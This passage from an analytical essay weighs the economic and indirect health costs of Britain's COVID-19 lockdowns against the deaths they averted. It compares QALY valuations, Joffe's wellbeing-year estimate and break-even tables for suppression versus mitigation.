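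Thomas says that a sudden drop followed by a quick recovery would not have this effect. Britain's output fell by about a tenth in 2020 but was back at its earlier level within about two years. It may still be lower than it would have been without the pandemic, but nobody can observe that difference. The formula is also open to doubt. It fits differences between rich and poor countries fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 across 180 countries, but those countries also differ in their schools, sanitation and hospitals, which do not disappear in a bad year. Thomas adds that British life expectancy began rising more slowly about three years after the 2007–09 crash, but this is one case, and the government cut public spending at the same time.

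### Weighing lost output against years of life

Another approach converts the years of life saved into money. The NHS does this when it decides whether to pay for a treatment, and values a QALY at up to £30,000 under guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). Miles, Stedman and Heald (2020), in *Stay at Home, Protect the National Health Service, Save Lives*, applied that figure to the lockdown of March to June 2020. They assumed that the lockdown saved between 20,000 and 440,000 lives, and that each life saved gained 5 or 10 QALYs and avoided £20,000 in hospital costs. They also assumed that the lockdown cost between 9% and 25% of a year's GDP. Even the lowest cost was 40% higher than the highest benefit.

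Their article for VoxEU, an economics website, sets out the case most favourable to lockdown. They start from the Imperial figure of 500,000 deaths and subtract about 60,000 that had already happened. The remaining 440,000 lives, at 10 QALYs each, come to 4.4 million QALYs, worth £132 billion at the NICE rate. They compare this with £200 billion of lost output, two thirds of the expected fall in GDP, because they assume people's own caution would have caused the rest.

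The result depends heavily on the price of a QALY. Dividing £200 billion by 4.4 million QALYs gives a break-even price of about £45,000. Miles and colleagues acknowledge that British officials often use £60,000, and at that price the benefit in this case is £264 billion. At Thomas's value of a year of life, £248,000, it is more than £1 trillion. Miles and colleagues object to much higher values because they would justify an NHS many times its present size. That is a good argument against the £750,000 that another group of economists had proposed, but not against £60,000.

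The number of lives saved is just as uncertain. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* says that the lower figure of 20,000 is arbitrary and that the higher one is an upper bound, because people differ in how easily they catch the virus. *Are We Better-Off?*, a study of Australia's lockdown, similarly warns that comparisons with a population that does nothing "significantly inflate the benefits of lockdowns". But *Reducing the basic reproduction number of COVID-19* values the benefits of a British lockdown at 8.3% of annual GDP even if hospitals have unlimited room, which almost equals the lowest cost in Miles and colleagues' range.

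None of this is an estimate of how many people the lockdown killed, because lost output is not money that the NHS would otherwise have spent on saving lives at £30,000 per year of life. The study also covers three months of strict lockdown and whether to extend it, so it is only indirect evidence about two years of switching restrictions on and off.

Ari Joffe, a Canadian intensive care doctor who had first supported lockdowns, reached a much harsher verdict in *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*. His unit was the wellbeing year, which is based on surveys that ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. A healthy person typically scores 8, and someone indifferent between living and dying scores 2, so one year of healthy life is worth 6 wellbeing years.

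For the whole world, he assumed that without lockdowns half the population would catch the virus and 0.3% of them would die. That gives 11.7 million deaths, which at 5 QALYs each come to about 360 million wellbeing years. He estimated that lockdowns would lose 1.2 billion wellbeing years to the recession, 333 million to loneliness and 280 million to unemployment, five times what they would save. He thought the true ratio was at least 50.

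Joffe's figure for the recession, which accounts for two thirds of the cost, depends on several assumptions. He took $50 trillion of lost output over ten years, assumed that governments would have spent 40% of it, and counted one lost QALY for every $100,000 they did not spend. He also blamed lockdowns for the entire loss. When critics objected that the recession would have happened anyway, he replied that employment and spending fell within weeks of the orders, and fell further where the rules were stricter. But places with stricter rules often had worse epidemics and more frightened people. If lockdowns caused half of all the costs he lists, the ratio drops from 5 to 2.5. It would drop further for Britain, where the population is older than the world's and the virus killed a larger share of those it infected. Joffe's method also counts unhappiness as well as death, so it cannot show that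 more people would have died.

### How many indirect deaths would reverse the ranking?

Counting all deaths, mitigation beats suppression only if

extra indirect deaths under suppression > extra COVID-19 deaths under mitigation.

The left-hand side is a difference, because mitigation also closes businesses for some months and fills hospitals. The inputs for the calculation are these:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
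|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths under mitigation | 250,000 | Report 9, assuming that every patient gets a bed |
| COVID-19 deaths under intermittent suppression | 13,000 | Report 9, trigger of 100 and R0 of 2.4 |
| Actual COVID-19 deaths | 185,000 | UK death certificates over two years |
| COVID-19 deaths with voluntary distancing | 90,000–140,000 | Riley's infections over 18 months, with an assumed IFR of 1–1.56% |
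| QALYs lost per COVID-19 death | 7 | Assumed, from government figures of about 6 to 8 |
| QALYs lost per indirect death | 10 | Assumed, from the December 2020 estimate for the recession |

In Riley's scenario, frightened people keep R at about 1 once intensive care is full. The next table shows how many extra indirect deaths would give the two policies the same total loss, measured first in deaths and then in QALYs.

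| Comparison | Break-even, counting deaths | QALYs at stake | Break-even, counting QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report 9's own figures | 237,000 | 1.66 million | 166,000 deaths |
| Actual deaths in place of 13,000 | 65,000 | 0.46 million | 46,000 deaths |
| Voluntary distancing in place of mitigation | 77,000–127,000 | 0.54–0.89 million | 54,000–89,000 deaths |

Report 9's own figures clearly favour suppression over mitigation, even with those deaths counted. If two years of on-off closures had doubled the indirect deaths in the July 2020 table, and restrictions had caused all of them, the total scaled up from England to Great Britain would be about 190,000, still below 237,000. Most of these deaths would be linked to care homes, emergency departments and cancelled operations, where mitigation would have done more damage.

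With the actual death toll, the result is close. The December estimate of 40,000 recession deaths in England corresponds to about 46,000 in Great Britain, which is the break-even figure in QALYs. If restrictions caused two thirds of the recession, as Miles and colleagues assumed, about 31,000 of those deaths are attributable to them, and suppression still gains more QALYs than it loses.

This comparison is unfair to suppression, however, because the 185,000 deaths happened in a real country with care home outbreaks, a late start and the Alpha variant, none of which were in the simulation that produced the 250,000. Bed shortages could also have raised the toll of mitigation to as much as 420,000, which would make the gap 235,000 again.

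Voluntary distancing weakens the case for suppression more lastingly, because frightened people would have cut their contacts under any policy. How much it weakens the case depends on how soon they would have done so. If they react late, Riley's infection figures imply between 170,000 and 260,000 deaths, roughly the original figure for mitigation. The government's December scenario also assumed a late reaction, and it produced 173,000 more COVID-19 deaths in a single winter.

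Comparing the voluntary distancing figures with the actual toll would leave no gap, since the actual 185,000 is more than 140,000. That comparison is also misleading, because the events that pushed the actual toll so far above 13,000 would have raised Riley's figures as well.

Counting QALYs makes the least difference of the three changes if each indirect death means about 10 lost QALYs. It lowers the break-even point from 237,000 deaths to 166,000, but this can change a lot with the age of the people who die indirectly. If they are mostly young people whom a recession harms for life, losing about 20 QALYs each, the break-even point is 83,000 deaths. If they are mostly care home residents, losing 2.8 each, it is nearly 600,000.

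Replacing the predicted toll with the actual one therefore has the largest effect. It removes 172,000 of the 237,000 deaths, and none of that reduction comes from counting indirect deaths.

The crucial uncertainty about the indirect effects is how much lost income shortens lives. If each COVID-19 death takes away ten years of life, about the average in the July paper, then 237,000 deaths take away 2.4 million years, or 13 days for each person in Great Britain. By Thomas's formula, a lasting 1% fall in GDP per head would take away as much. If he is right, two years of repeated closures could easily have taken away more years of life than they saved compared with mitigation, provided that they left the country permanently poorer than mitigation would have. The government's estimates imply that lost income has a far weaker effect.

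Counting illness as well as deaths could also change the conclusion. The December paper put the loss of healthy life among people living through the pandemic and the recession at up to 2 million QALYs in England, mostly from poor mental health and physical conditions such as back pain. That is more than the 1.66 million QALYs at stake on Report 9's figures. But the Department of Health and Social Care could not say how much of this loss came from the restrictions, and mitigation would have left many more people with long COVID.
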